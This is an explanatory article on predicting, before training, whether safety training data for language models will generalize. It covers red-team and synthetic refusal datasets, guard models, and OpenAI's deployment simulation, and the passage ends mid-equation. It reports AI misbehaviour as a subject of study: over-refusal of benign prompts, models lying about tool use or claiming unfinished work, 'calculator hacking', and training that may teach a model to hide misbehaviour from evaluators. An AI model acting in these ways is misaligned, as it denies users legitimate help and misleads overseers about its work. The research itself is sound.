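# Predicting whether safety training data will generalize before training on it

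## The forecasting problem and its terms

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and act within its developer's rules.

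People can inspect and edit safety training datasets before training, but the effect of the data shows only later, in deployment traffic, which is the prompts and conversations that a released model receives from users and programs. Developers normally learn how well the training generalizes by running it and testing the result. In 2026 several research groups asked whether they could learn some of this earlier, from candidate data, meaning a dataset that has been built but not yet trained on.

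### How safety training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair each prompt with the answer they want and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more likely. A safety dataset might include a request for help stalking someone, answered with a refusal, and a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, answered with ordinary technical help.

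Preference training starts with a labeller reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning because the language model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from worked examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains.

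In synthetic preference data, a model rather than a person marks the better of two model-written answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says such data is easy to produce in bulk but may carry over the judging model's biases. It lists critiques based on written safety rules as another source of feedback, with the drawback that the rules never cover everything. Developers can also target known weaknesses with a red-team dataset, a set of prompts from people or models trying to make a model misbehave.

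Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the whole sequence openly in *Olmo 3*, publishing the data, code and intermediate versions of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Their reasoning model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Companies with a product to maintain rarely stop after one pass. They keep revising the preference data, test prompts and safety policies, which is why the textbook describes RLHF as an ongoing process.

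### Why the training has to generalize

No dataset lists every request. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. For comparison, *WildGuard* (2024) describes a training set of 86,759 prompts and prompt-response pairs, both harmful and benign, selected partly for breadth. That is about three seconds of ChatGPT's traffic. (WildGuard itself is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.)

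Traffic also changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, and that users double the number of distinct tasks they have tried within six months of signing up. A model whose safety data was written in English about last year's uses will therefore receive many out-of-distribution requests, meaning requests that differ from the training examples in some stated respect, such as language, format or task.

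Training examples alone cannot guarantee that a model will extend them as the developer intends. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with a variant of Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. "Saferous" means safe while a condition holds and dangerous otherwise, where the condition can be any that holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment. Every training example that rewards safe behaviour therefore rewards saferous behaviour equally. For example, if the condition is "the request is in English", a dataset of English refusals fits both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English". Researchers call it mismatched generalization when a model's abilities extend further than its safety training does.

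The argument is logically correct, but it applies equally to every kind of learning, and models do generalize. Something besides the data, such as the model's existing tendencies or the training method, must therefore favour one reading over the other, and a forecaster who ignores this factor is guessing about it.

### What counts as a failure, and how text becomes numbers

Safety training can fail by being too weak or too strong. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Many such tests use jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. The opposite error is over-refusal, which Anthropic defines as refusing to respond to benign prompts. It typically happens because a harmless request resembles a harmful one. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so forecasting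 attack success or over-refusal alone is of little use for judging whether a dataset is good.

To compare datasets by machine, researchers turn texts into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers. Embeddings make it possible to compute three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- A diversity score is a number for how varied a dataset is, computed without reference to any target.
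- Coverage is the share of a target set of prompts, topics or behaviours that has a close example in the training data.
- Distribution distance is a number for how different two collections of text are as wholes.

A dataset can be highly diverse and still cover little of the traffic that matters. Embeddings and activations are both lists of numbers. An embedding usually comes from a separate, general-purpose model, so it is the same whichever model the developer means to train. Activations are the numbers that the model to be trained computes while it processes a text.

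### The task stated formally

Let $M$ be the model before the planned safety training, $D$ the candidate data and $Q$ the deployment traffic. Training $M$ on $D$ with settings $c$ (how fast, how long, which weights) gives a new model, $M_D$. The quantity of interest is its failure rate on traffic:

$$R(M, D, Q) = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\left[\,M_D \text{ fails on } x\,\right]$$

A forecast is an estimate $\hat{R}$ made from $M$, $D$ and $Q$ without doing the full training run. "Fails" needs a fixed definition, which in practice is usually the verdict of a guard model or another language model acting as judge. $Q$ may be all traffic or a stated part of it, such as harmful requests.

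The problem statement includes the settings $c$ because the same data can give different results under different settings. For this reason, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, write the trained model as a function of the starting model, the data and the settings. Results also depend on the order of examples and other random choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends comparing runs with different random seeds to judge how reliable a forecast is. Strictly speaking, $R$ is a distribution of possible values, and a single training run gives one sample from it.

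Published versions of the task are narrower. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask for the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure mode, such as sycophancy. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define a similar task, Data2Behavior, in which the estimate is computed from the dataset and the untrained model. Chen and colleagues measure the outcome on multiple-choice questions as a proxy for behaviour in real conversations, so their version omits $Q$. They also study how far bad behaviour spreads from flawed data. It is not known whether good behaviour spreads from safety data in the same way, so evidence about one should count only partly toward the other.

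A small calculation shows why $Q$ matters. Suppose that 98% of traffic has a close example in the training data, and the trained model fails on 0.5% of it. The other 2% has no close example, and there the model fails 40% of the time. Then

$$R = 0.98 \times 0.005 + 0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.0049 + 0.0080 = 0.0129$$

The total failure rate is 1.29%, and the uncovered 2% of traffic causes 62% of the failures. The failure rate on a test set resembling the training data would be 0.5%, which understates the total by a factor of about 2.6. Halving the failure rate on covered traffic would lower the total to about 1.05%, while covering half of the uncovered traffic would lower it to about 0.90%.

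The numbers are invented, but the difficulty is general. If the failure rate on uncovered traffic were 10% instead of 40%, the total would be 0.69%, and if it were 70%, the total would be 1.89%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the behaviour that the data gives the least information about. A developer can measure how much traffic is uncovered but can't get the failure rate on that traffic from the same measurement.

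### Three levels of evidence

Forecasts differ in what the forecaster is allowed to use, and the cost rises with the evidence.

The forecasts that require the fewest resources use only the candidate dataset and whatever is known about the traffic. They include measures of diversity, coverage and distance, as well as judgments by a person or language model that reads the examples. Such a forecast is the same for every model, which the saferous argument suggests must sometimes be wrong.

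A forecaster who also has access to the untrained model can investigate what that particular model would learn from the examples. The forecaster can test how often it already misbehaves, or record its activations on the candidate data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. It groups related features to form hypotheses about which behaviours a dataset will teach, and checks them against a post-training run.

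The evidence that takes the most compute to gather comes from trained models. These are either pilot runs, which are small training runs used to predict the result of a larger one, or earlier models with known outcomes. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medical advice, and measured how often the behaviour appeared in others, such as do-it-yourself advice. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a straight line after a standard statistical transformation of both rates. They then fitted the line to all but one model and used it to predict the one left out. The median $R^2$, the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers.

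That is encouraging, but the line only converts a model's rate in the training domain into a rate elsewhere. To use it, a forecaster still has to train the model and measure the first rate, or estimate that rate some other way.

In practice researchers mix the levels. The best forecaster that Chen and colleagues built combines a language model's assessment of the dataset, the model's misbehaviour rate before training, and how often each failure mode emerged in earlier runs. They found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or failure mode. But their datasets ranged from harmless questions about astronomy to examples written to induce misbehaviour, and two competing drafts of a real safety dataset would differ far less, so the result supports data-only methods somewhat less than it may seem to.

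### How to score a forecast

The least demanding test is to predict direction, meaning whether the failure rate will go up or down. This may be enough for a developer deciding whether a dataset is safe to use at all.

Choosing among candidate datasets requires ranking them. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) measures how well two orderings agree. A value of 1 means they are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) reports it alongside Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Suppose a forecaster predicts failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for three datasets, and the true rates are 4%, 5% and 20%. The rank correlation is 1, even though every predicted rate is much too low.

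Deciding whether a model is fit to release requires a calibrated rate, meaning a predicted rate that matches the frequency people later observe. The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Lower scores are better.

A useless method can do well on any of these scores, so a forecast should be compared with a naive baseline. In the test set that Chen and colleagues used, the failure mode emerged in only about 22% of cases, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time. They therefore report accuracy on a set rebalanced so that the failure emerged in half the cases. They also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged received a higher forecast than one where it did not. Guessing gives an AUROC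 of 0.5.

Their results also show that a forecaster can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. The combined forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. When they gave the same signals to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and let it weigh them itself, the AUROC was nearly as good at 0.785, but the Brier score was worse at 0.206. Always answering 22%, the overall frequency, would have given a better Brier score of about 0.17.

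When a new model replaces an earlier one, the simplest forecast is that rates of misbehaviour will not change, and this forecast is hard to beat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) predicted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release by having a finished but unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. This is easier than forecasting before training, since the model already exists. Across three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions did not beat the "no change" forecast overall. They were better in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were better in 8.

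The two findings are compatible. Some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every release and others are rare, so even last year's rates would correlate well with this year's. Cases where the rate changed are more informative, and Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change correctly in 84% of them. They also badly underestimated one behaviour, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2.

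### Why forecast at all

The obvious reason to predict a safety dataset's effects before training on it is the cost of training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices. But most of that was pretraining, which a developer does not repeat for each new safety dataset. Post-training took about nine days, partly because they ran its stages several times to find good settings. The supervised stage alone took 36 hours on 1,024 processors, or roughly $74,000 at the same prices.

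Small training runs cost almost nothing. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) estimates that its largest preference-training runs could cost as little as $3 for small models and $20 for models of about 70 billion parameters. The safety evaluations took 1,029 hours of computing, compared with about 45 for the training. Forecasting whether the training would generalize would have saved little unless it also replaced some of the evaluations.

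Speed matters separately from money, because a developer who can compare twenty drafts of a dataset in an afternoon will try changes that nobody would try if each took nine days. Chen and colleagues add that a forecast can be made before a misaligned model exists. They consider this especially important where AI systems run their own training experiments and no person is there to catch a bad result.

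The last reason to forecast before training is that it leaves the tests unused, so they can still measure generalization. When a developer finds a failure, adds similar examples to the data and retrains, the score on that test improves. In the calculation above, the test prompts have moved from the uncovered slice to the covered one, but the model may still fail on 40% of the remaining uncovered traffic. The test no longer measures how the model handles prompts the data doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of this can overfit a model to the evaluations, and may even train it to hide misbehaviour instead of dropping it.

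Forecasts can become less reliable in the same way if a developer edits the data until the prediction looks good. When Chen and colleagues removed the training examples that their forecasting signals flagged, the models trained on the remaining data did better on the multiple-choice questions that the forecaster had learned to predict. In an audit of open-ended conversations with one of those models, GPT-4.1, its advantage over the version trained on the unedited data was within the margin of error.

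## How red-team and synthetic safety data are made, and what they leave out

Someone who forecasts from candidate data can study only the examples in the finished dataset, which lacks the prompts that nobody thought to write and those discarded during production. A developer who kept a log can recover the discarded prompts, but few published datasets include one, and the number discarded can be large.

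### Human red-teaming

Early safety datasets came from people trying to make models misbehave. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers in the United States to try to get harmful responses from a model in conversation. They released 38,961 of these attacks. HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released the same year, used a similar method for its harmlessness half. At each turn, a worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and the other was treated as the preferred answer in training.

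The HH-RLHF crowdworkers wrote in English, to a chat model, about harms they could think of in 2022. They picked the more harmful answer to continue each conversation, which steered it further towards harm, so the dataset has few examples of a model turning a bad conversation into a useful one. The preferred answer only had to be less harmful than the other, so a vague evasion was enough, and Bai and colleagues later reported that their crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers. A forecaster who checked which topics the prompts covered would have missed this preference for evasion, because it was in the labels.

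### Pooling public prompts

Once many such datasets were public, it became cheaper to start from other people's prompts. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and reduced them to 1,000 training examples:

1. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates using three measures of text similarity, which left 40,961 instructions.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted these into eight harm categories, such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers wrote a safety policy for each category.
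3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, received each instruction with the matching policy and produced reasoning and an answer.
4. GPT-4o rated every result out of 10 for safety, for use of the right policy and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers dropped the rest.
5. They trimmed these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing the example with the highest discard score.

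The discard score of an example $x$ is $p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$, where $p_s$ is the share of the current dataset that comes from the same source and $p_c$ is the share in the same harm category. If either share is below average, the score is zero, so the rule removes only examples whose source and category are both well represented.

The first step showed that more than nine in ten of the collected instructions were redundant. Many of the questions in BeaverTails, one of the 18 sources, came from the conversations that Ganguli and colleagues released. A developer who pools several public datasets may therefore gain much less variety than the row count suggests.

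The rating step is more worrying for generalization. It removed 94% of the remaining prompts based on how well DeepSeek-R1 had answered them. If R1 answers some kind of request badly, few examples of it will remain. The final step can't restore them, because it only balances sources and categories among the examples that are left. Wang and colleagues made sure the mix of categories stayed diverse, but a category can keep its share of the dataset while losing its hardest prompts.

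Pooling also narrows the format. The 2022 crowdworkers held conversations, whereas STAR-1 contains only single instructions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks, that most alignment datasets contain mainly short, single-turn exchanges.

Even so, the 1,000 examples worked well when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on them. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating R1. The share of safe answers on four test sets rose by 40 percentage points on average, while scores on reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points. The 8-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers rose from 55.7% to 94.6%. The gain shrank from 54.5 points for the smallest model to 27.7 for the largest, which had started out safer.

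The comparison between training sets is more useful for forecasting than the headline gain. On two of the models, training on 1,000 examples with lower GPT-4o ratings gave a safety rate 11.9 points below that of the top-rated 1,000. Training on SafeChain, an earlier dataset of 40,000 safety examples with written-out reasoning, gave a rate 20.9 points below that of the top-rated set. So the size of a dataset is a poor predictor of its effect, and another model's ratings of the answers seem to help predict it, at least between datasets built in similar ways.

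STAR-1 contains only harmful prompts, and models trained on it refused too many safe ones. Wang and colleagues measured this on XSTest, a test whose safe prompts are worded like harmful ones. Two models trained on STAR-1 avoided over-refusal only 68.9% of the time. When the researchers added harmless variants of the training prompts, this rose to 78.1%, but the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

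### Refusals the model writes itself

STAR-1 trains a model to imitate another model's answers, which can change its style as well as its decisions. Some developers instead have the model write its own refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) does this for political manipulation, training a model that should refuse requests for propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer ordinary questions about politics.

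They generated prompts from a hierarchy of topics, subtopics and specific intentions, then phrased the requests in the voices of different personas. Uncontrolled generation tends to produce short prompts, so they also set target lengths. They then gave each harmful prompt to Qwen3-8B, the model they planned to train, with an instruction to refuse it. They checked each answer with the guard model WildGuard and kept only confirmed refusals in the dataset.

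A single pass of this procedure dropped 8,009 prompts, or 19.88% of the total, because either the model complied despite an explicit instruction to refuse or WildGuard failed to recognise a refusal. If the first explanation accounts for most of them, the dataset lacks the requests that the model is most likely to fulfil, and nothing in the finished file would show that they are missing.

López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, the model tries again with increasingly forceful instructions for up to four rounds, which left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. The second attaches a neutral refusal, written for a different prompt, to each prompt that failed. This takes less work, but the borrowed refusal doesn't address the request. They don't claim that either repair produces a better final model, so it is unclear how much the missing refusals hurt the model in the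 first place.

### Transfer or blanket refusal

The same study has one of the most striking cases of apparent generalization in this literature, but the model also began refusing most of the safe prompts it was tested on. López-Ávila and colleagues trained it on harmful political prompts alone, using the version with repeated attempts. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three broad tests of harmful requests fell from 0.2626 to 0.0014, while the number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that it refused rose from 5 to 185.

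The fall in unsafe answers could mean that the model learned something general about harm, or that it became quicker to refuse anything sensitive. The model would refuse harmful prompts in either case, so telling the two apart requires testing it on harmless prompts, which a model that had learned about harm would still answer.

One simple way to read the two rates together is to combine them into a single number:

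$$J = (1 - u) - f$$

Here $u$ is the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts and $f$ is the rate of refusals on harmless ones. A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does a model that answers every harmful prompt unsafely and never refuses a harmless one. Qwen3-8B scored $0.7374 - 0.02 = 0.72$ before training and $0.9986 - 0.74 = 0.26$ after, so by this measure it became much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

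The number is rough because the two rates come from different prompts and different guard models. XSTest is also deliberately tricky, so this model would not refuse 74% of everyday requests. But the problem seems to have been avoidable. ThinkSafe, an earlier study on which López-Ávila and colleagues based their method, trained the same model on harmful prompts of many kinds. Its published rates average 0.056 for unsafe answers and 0.012 for over-refusal, which gives a $J$ of 0.93. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the length of training, so the breadth of the prompts may not fully explain the difference.

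Harmless training data reduced the over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues rewrote their prompts as pairs of one harmful and one harmless request on the same subject. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests to training cut refusals of unseen harmless prompts of this type from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts fell less, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The unseen pairs came from prompts made with an earlier version of the same generator, so they are only mildly out-of-distribution.

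The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced answers from an outside dataset with answers written by Qwen3-8B and checked by WildGuard. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers rose modestly. These results come from one topic and mostly from one model, but they suggest that two datasets with identical harmful prompts can produce very different rates of over-refusal, so a forecast of over-refusal should start from the harmless examples.

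### Which safety examples help

Developers often fine-tune a model further after its safety training, for example on mathematics or translation. This can weaken its refusals, so they often mix in some safety examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked in *DataRx* which examples are worth adding.

In one experiment, researchers gave three models harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset. They sorted the prompts for each model into easy ones, which it already refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. To make the comparison fair, they gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its target answer. All three models had lower attack success rates after training on the hard prompts than after training on the easy ones.

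Their selection method, DataRx, replaces this two-way split with a score. It uses activations from 100 example refusals and 100 example harmful answers to find an average position for each group. For any prompt and answer, it then computes how much closer the activations are to the refusal average than to the harmful average. Call this quantity $R$. The score of a safety example is

$$R(\text{prompt, reference refusal}) - R(\text{prompt, model's own answer})$$

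A high score means the reference answer is a much clearer refusal than anything the model currently writes. DataRx selects the examples with the highest scores.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. These are the average attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta:

| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
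|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% |
| Random selection | 59.23% | 7.50% |
| Refusals only, balanced across harm categories | 27.89% | 6.04% |
| Selected by DataRx | 13.70% | 4.31% |

Adding roughly 70 to 100 randomly chosen examples from BeaverTails, a well-known safety dataset, nearly tripled the attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy examples in the dataset caused the increase. A forecaster who assumed that adding safety data can only help would not have predicted this increase.

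Comparing 59.23% with 13.70% overstates DataRx's advantage, because DataRx considers only refusals and the random selection doesn't. Compared with the balanced set of refusals, which is a fairer baseline, DataRx roughly halves the attack success rate with BeaverTails and lowers it by less than two points with Aegis. So most of the benefit came from choosing examples that are refusals, and a smaller but worthwhile part came from choosing refusals that the model lacked. But in tests on one of the seven tasks, over-refusal generally rose as attack success fell.

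The prompts that *Safety for Whom?* lost may have been the most useful ones. Single-pass generation discards prompts on which the model fails to refuse, and Zhang and colleagues found that such prompts are the most useful to train on. But they studied how to preserve existing safety training, and the finding may not hold for the initial training. The finding also means that an example's value depends on the model, so a score computed from the dataset alone can't reflect it.

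### Preferences labelled by a model

In 2022 Bai and colleagues also introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with a model's. They wrote a list of principles and had a model use them to criticise and revise its own answers. In a second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and those choices served as the preference labels.

Synthetic preference data has the same gaps as its prompts, and also reflects the biases of the model that labels it. If that model favours long answers, for example, the trained model may learn to give long answers rather than safe ones. A test that uses the same model as judge will not reveal this, because the judge will also score long answers higher.

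Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, designed an experiment with this problem in mind. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model operates simulated tools, for example to update a patient's prescription. Most of the requests are legitimate, and the danger is that the model will carry them out carelessly. Plaut ran 27 models or model variants on every task and had two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, score each attempt for safety from 0 to 3 using a written rubric. Two attempts at the same task became a preference pair if their scores differed by at least 2.

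Plaut then trained four models by DPO on pairs from half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. For each model, one judge labeled the training pairs and the other scored the results. The judges differ, with GPT-5 mini giving safety scores about 0.4 points lower than Qwen on average across all the untrained models Plaut tested. Safety training still greatly improved the safety scores, despite the new tasks and the change of judge. When Plaut then trained the models for helpfulness, they kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness.

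The models had therefore learned more than the quirks of one judge. But both judges followed the same rubric, which deducts points when an agent takes a risky action without asking the user first, so stopping to ask is a reliable way to score well with either. In one of Plaut's examples, a safety-trained agent responded to the prescription request by asking for the dosage. It got full marks for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, which Plaut considers slightly generous.

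Across all the training runs, helpfulness tended to fall as safety rose (linear fit, $R^2 = 0.77$). None of the trained models learned to be both very safe and very helpful, even though the training data contained attempts that were both. Like the XSTest result, this suggests that the models learned caution more readily than judgement. A stricter test would change the rubric as well as the judge.

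The training algorithm can matter as much as the labels. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on the same preference data with four different methods. Their safety data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a human-preference dataset, so the result says nothing about synthetic labels as such. DPO is familiar from the previous section. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, KTO learns from answers marked good or bad one at a time, and ORPO combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model answered when it should have refused:

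| Training method | Unseen prompts from the training dataset | BeaverTails evaluation set | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

On prompts like the training data, all four methods looked acceptable, and KTO looked slightly better than PPO. On DataAdvisor, which none of the models had trained on, KTO failed 37.1% of the time and PPO 0.4%. Over-refusal doesn't explain the difference, since false refusals stayed at or below 2.2% for every method. However, the harmless prompts were ordinary and less tricky than XSTest's. The training settings also differed between methods, so the results compare complete training recipes. Still, any forecast based only on the dataset would have been the same for all four methods, and badly wrong for at least two of them.

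### What public test sets hide

Developers build training sets from public prompts and often test on public prompts too. For instance, STAR-1's pool includes HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful requests, so a good HarmBench score from a model trained on STAR-1 would be hard to interpret.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for this effect in ten guard models, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it was much weaker than the other two on the public prompts.

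Some of these gaps come partly from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard model that lets nearly everything through will score higher on the public set. This seems to explain why LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Working back from Young's figures suggests that it caught nearly the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, about 22% of the public ones and 19% of the new ones. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives a fall from about 91% to roughly a third, so the mix of prompts can't be the only reason for its gap.

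Young suggests that the guard models may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also subtler. Many present a harmful aim as business or research, and in one example someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. A guard model could miss such prompts even if it had never seen the public ones. Some might also be harmless if the person is telling the truth, although the annotators agreed closely on the labels.

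Exposure to public tests could similarly help explain why some newer models resist jailbreaks better than older ones. Xu and colleagues measured resistance with HarmBench prompts and concluded from two additional experiments that exposure to HarmBench could not be the only cause. The scores may still be somewhat inflated, but this is evidence against dismissing every improvement on a public test as memorization.

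Errors in guard models matter twice to someone forecasting from data, because researchers use these models both to build datasets and to grade the results. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard to choose which refusals to train on and to measure refusals after training. Recognising a refusal is easier than the task Young set, so the fall to 41.5% doesn't directly apply here. But if a guard model misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as a refusal, such answers can enter the training data and then count as successes in the test.

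## Sampling deployment traffic to learn what a model will face

Developers cannot observe future deployment traffic, so they estimate it from past conversations. They can also replay those conversations with a new model, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation.

### What a sample of conversations contains

Williams and colleagues studied the method using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 releases, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers picked user messages at random and kept each conversation only up to and including the chosen message. The part they kept is called a prefix. For example, if someone asks for a packing list, gets one, and then asks whether a penknife can go in hand luggage, the prefix might end with the penknife question.

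Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying information. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), the team behind WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, also used Microsoft's Presidio tool and name-recognition software to find personal details, and replaced IP addresses with scrambled codes. Researchers can still use the codes to link conversations that probably came from the same person. Removing personal details may change the few requests that depend on them, such as a request for a named person's home address.

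OpenAI's sample covers only ordinary text chats from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, the coding agent Codex, conversations with file attachments, and requests that outside programs send directly to the models. Someone with harmful plans has a reason to choose a temporary chat, so the sample may understate how common harmful requests are.

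### Replaying conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Sample prefixes from recent conversations with the model now in use.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a list of categories and a grading prompt for each, then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
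5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, 11 of which were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concerned honesty, such as whether the model invented facts or claimed to have finished work it hadn't done. They simulated only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns had not meaningfully improved the estimates in early experiments.

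The 0.91 correlation between predicted and observed rates, mentioned in the first section, comes from 60 category-release pairs. Predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

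The researchers compared these forecasts with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the existing test in 7 of 13 (54%). However, three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts and the test therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, the scores would be 9 of 10 and 7 of 10, a much smaller gap.

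These figures, in cases per 100,000 replies, help explain why the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat the "no change" guess:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

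The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its predictions were poor for fabricated facts and for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the predicted rate.

The statistical test gives more weight to common categories, so fabricated facts had a large effect on the result. Without that category, the simulation would have performed better in the comparison. An earlier version of the analysis did find that it performed slightly better, but only because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Because a few categories largely determine the score, the test is weak evidence either way. The forecasts were also not made entirely in advance, since Williams and colleagues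 improved their software and revised the predictions after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes.

### Changed prompts and an unrealistic environment

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the test environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the misbehaviour rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s traffic, and $r(X)$ for the real rate after release. Then

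$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

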